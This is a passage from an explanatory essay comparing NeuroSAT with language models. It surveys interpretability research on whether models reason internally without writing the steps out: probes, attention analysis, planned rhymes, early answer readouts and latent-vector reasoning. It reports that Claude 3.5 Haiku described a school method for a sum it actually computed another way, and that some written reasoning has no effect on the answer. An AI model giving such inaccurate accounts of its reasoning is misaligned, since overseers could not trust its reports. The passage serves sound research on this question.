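| 4 | 48 | 96 |
| 12 | 33 | 93 |
| 24 | 17 | 94 |

The fine-tuned model labelled all the test statements correctly, but with 24 statements its attention revealed little about which ones mattered. The scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because in a one-step proof the classifier presumably only had to tell a fact from the rule that applies to it, and the model might attend to facts and rules differently anyway.

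Hou and colleagues didn't test whether LLaMA's verdict depends on these attention patterns. They intervened only on GPT-2 models that they had trained to output the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. In these models, they removed some of the heads, the units that divide up a transformer's attention. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on numbers of a particular size greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the 40% most focused on particular positions barely reduced it. This is good evidence that the GPT-2 models use the numbers' sizes, but those models output a number rather than a verdict.

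Other studies suggest that training on yes-or-no answers often produces shortcuts. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) found that BERT, an earlier language model, used statistical features to do well on logic problems like those in its training data, but failed on problems drawn from a different distribution. Such features are very difficult to remove from training data because there can be countless complicated ones. NeuroSAT's training pairs are one attempt to remove them.

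*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) analyses how the training data determine whether a simplified transformer learns a shortcut or an algorithm. The task is to predict whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. The transformer can learn to answer yes when both nodes have many neighbours, or it can learn to combine short connections into longer ones. With L layers, the second method works on graphs where any two connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart. It finds which nodes can reach each other by repeatedly multiplying a table of connections, which doesn't produce a path, so a correct yes can again come without a witness.

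### A correct sum that arrives too late

A model can also compute the right solution without using it for its verdict. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small language models whether worked solutions to simple arithmetic problems were valid. In one example, the solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 and concludes that Jane has 16 apples. The models had been trained on ordinary text, not just on verdicts.

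The models often failed to detect this kind of error, in which both numbers are wrong but match. When only one number was wrong, they usually detected the error, although the weakest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, did so only about 60% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 12% on matching errors. Yet all four models completed the sum correctly every time they had to do it themselves.

The order of the computation explains this. In the middle layers, certain attention heads compare the digits of the stated result with those of the conclusion. A linear probe could recover the correct result, 13, only from later layers, after this comparison. Bertolazzi and colleagues then added the activations from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where the correct result was readable, to layer 1. Accuracy on matching errors rose by around 81%, which must mean percentage points, since the paper describes the gap as effectively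 closed.

Before the intervention, the solution was readable and correct, but the verdict didn't depend on it. The experiment also shows that the model could use the correct result for its verdict if that result were available early enough.

A probe for sums could learn to add, rather than read a result the model has already computed. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), simple probes found the correct result over 90% of the time, even for sums the model got wrong. According to the paper, the activations most likely contain partial, noisy information about the result, and the probe refines it.

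In other cases, a verdict that seems hidden can mostly be recovered from the model's output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. It answered yes every time, although half were invalid. A linear probe ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time, and the gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The model's scores for "yes" were consistently too high, and correcting for this raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

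In another task, an ant moves around a grid and the model has to say whether a given final position is right. For short paths, the probes did somewhat better than the output scores (0.70 against 0.59, where guessing gives 0.50). For long paths, neither was much better than guessing (0.58 and 0.54). The probes tested for the verdict, not the ant's position, so they don't show how the model tracked the short paths.

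### Middle steps and planned rhymes

The clearest evidence of unwritten reasoning comes from a model that generates text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model. They trained a more interpretable copy of parts of the model, with 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how these features affect one another, then tested their findings by changing activations in the original model.

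When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The features suggest that it first identifies the state as Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers instead replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

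The change produced the specific new answer the account had predicted, which is strong evidence that the answer depends on the middle step. But the model also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step reasoning was only part of what it did.

The same study found planning in rhymed verse. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In one poem, they tried this kind of intervention at different positions, and it had an effect only at the line break.

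A planned rhyme is much smaller than a satisfying assignment because it sets only the last word of a line, and the model still has to find the words that lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so they show that the model can reason this way but not how often it does.

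The model's own explanations can't be relied on to show the reasoning it doesn't write out. When it added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the sum and another computed its last digit, 5. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the usual school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Unwritten reasoning steps may also be hard for models to learn. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) concludes that models can learn to chain facts together without writing out the steps, but only with a lot of training data.

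### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

Many current models write out a chain of thought before answering. If their activations contain the final answer before the chain ends, developers could stop the model sooner and would know that the rest of the text did not produce the answer.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point in a model's reasoning at which its answer becomes fixed. Cutting off the reasoning after each step and having the model answer immediately can locate this point, but it takes an extra run for every step. The paper therefore trains probes to find the point from activations in a single run. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the answer seems to be fixed before the model starts reasoning. The reasoning it then writes is often sound but has no effect on the answer.

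An early readout can be misleading, though, because while a model considers several candidates, its activations have to contain whichever one it is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated that candidate from the final answer. They used puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another of the same kind to predict its final answer.

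| Model | Next candidate | Guessing | Final answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The probes could easily identify the next candidate but could hardly identify the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, their accuracy on the final answer was no better than chance 16 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model first wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Someone who tested only the last position might have concluded that the model had already computed its final answer.

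In a second setting, where Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in its thinking mode, the result was reversed, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, the questions and the type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so we can't tell which caused the reversal. Han and colleagues also tried to change the answer by intervening, but the interventions failed the team's own validity checks.

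Other probes predict whether an answer will be correct rather than what it will be. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) used them to stop reasoning early. But a probe can predict success just by detecting easy questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that run the same layers several times. Activations from early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer, added little to a prediction based on question difficulty and simpler signals such as the model's confidence. They could still help distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

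### Does the answer depend on the early signal?

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from a model's written reasoning into another run. Only some of the copied activations led to the right answer there, so some contain enough information to determine the answer. But activations from late in the reasoning may contain an answer that the model has already written, which would not be evidence of hidden reasoning.

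The paper also compares the states that worked with those that didn't, and uses the difference to steer the model on the same question. This produced correct answers more often than the written reasoning did. But if sorting the states requires knowing the right answer, some of the improvement may come from that knowledge.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) instead erased the direction that corresponds to the answer. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for one 7-billion-parameter model and up to 38% for another, each on a different task. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure reached 55%, with the largest effect in the late layers. These results show that the model's output depends on this direction, but not that the model determined the answer early, because erasing the direction just before the model writes the answer would disrupt the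 output however the model had reached that answer.

According to Han and colleagues' summary, Cox and colleagues (2026) went further by reading an answer before the written reasoning began and then steering that answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures when a model's preference among the possible answers becomes stable. It includes only a small intervention pilot and does not claim to control the final answer.

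### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some models replace the written chain of thought with vectors. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two of them, Coconut and CODI, with the same pair of equations:

h_t = F(x, e_1, …, e_t)

e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

Here x is the prompt, F is the transformer, and h_t is its activation vector at the last position. The function g either leaves this vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation, and the result becomes the next input. After a set number of these steps, the model writes its answer in words.

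Of the language models in this section, Coconut and CODI look most like NeuroSAT, because they repeatedly apply the same weights to their own vectors. But they are trained very differently from NeuroSAT. Coconut starts from written reasoning and gradually replaces parts of it with vectors, while CODI learns to match the activations of a model that writes out its reasoning. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) notes that both learn from correct worked solutions.

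Training on final answers alone seems to be less effective. In a graph task from *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026), a model trained this way learned to carry out only a few steps internally. The paper suggests that the answer is too weak a signal for discovering all the steps, and during training it adds a linear layer that must predict each intermediate node from the activations. A weak signal isn't always an obstacle, since NeuroSAT learned a many-step search from a single bit per formula. NeuroSAT's design may help, because every iteration uses the same weights, so a better update rule improves every iteration.

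*SIM-CoT* (2025) makes the vectors readable by design. During training, a second language model has to reconstruct the k-th written step, with words y_1, y_2 and so on, from the k-th vector z_k. The loss for that step is

−Σ log p(y_j | z_k, y_1, …, y_(j−1))

Developers discard this second model after training. The loss ensures that the vectors contain information about the steps, but by itself it doesn't ensure that the answer depends on that information. The second model is also powerful enough that it may fill in words the vectors don't determine.

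*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) examined how the vectors change from step to step. CODI's vectors move between two clusters and eventually settle, and its correct answers tend to come from short, simple paths. In Coconut, correct answers tend to follow more movement. NeuroSAT's embeddings also settle once they encode a solution, but nobody has shown that CODI's clusters correspond to candidate answers. These findings are correlations from ordinary runs, and easy questions could produce both short paths and correct answers.

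*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) proposes a more direct test. If Coconut's vectors encode its reasoning, targeted changes to them should change the answer. A change would be most informative if researchers could predict the new answer, as with Texas and California. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model still has the prompt and could work out the answer again from it.

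### How far the comparison with NeuroSAT goes

Language models and NeuroSAT both build up information over repeated steps, and researchers can read out a candidate answer from either well before the network settles on one. NeuroSAT has a candidate assignment after one iteration, but it usually isn't the final one. The next candidate in a language model's chain of thought may not be its final answer either, so researchers need to test what an early readout predicts for both kinds of network.

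NeuroSAT always has two embeddings per variable, so researchers know where to look for a solution and what a complete one would be. A language model has no fixed place for an intermediate step such as "the state containing Dallas". Researchers have to decide which steps to look for and find the relevant activations among many others, and they can easily miss steps they didn't expect.

In a language model, the same activations that might contain a final answer also have to produce the next word, which is why the probes for early answers gave misleading results. Everything NeuroSAT computes, by contrast, goes toward answering a single yes/no question.

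Language models differ from NeuroSAT most in their training data. NeuroSAT never received a satisfying assignment, while language models learn from text full of facts, proofs and worked sums. An intermediate step in their activations may come from the many such steps in that text, so it isn't evidence that training on verdicts alone produces solutions. The 2-SAT transformer described earlier is a better test, since it uses the same architecture as language models but learned from labels alone. It tested assignments without having to choose one.
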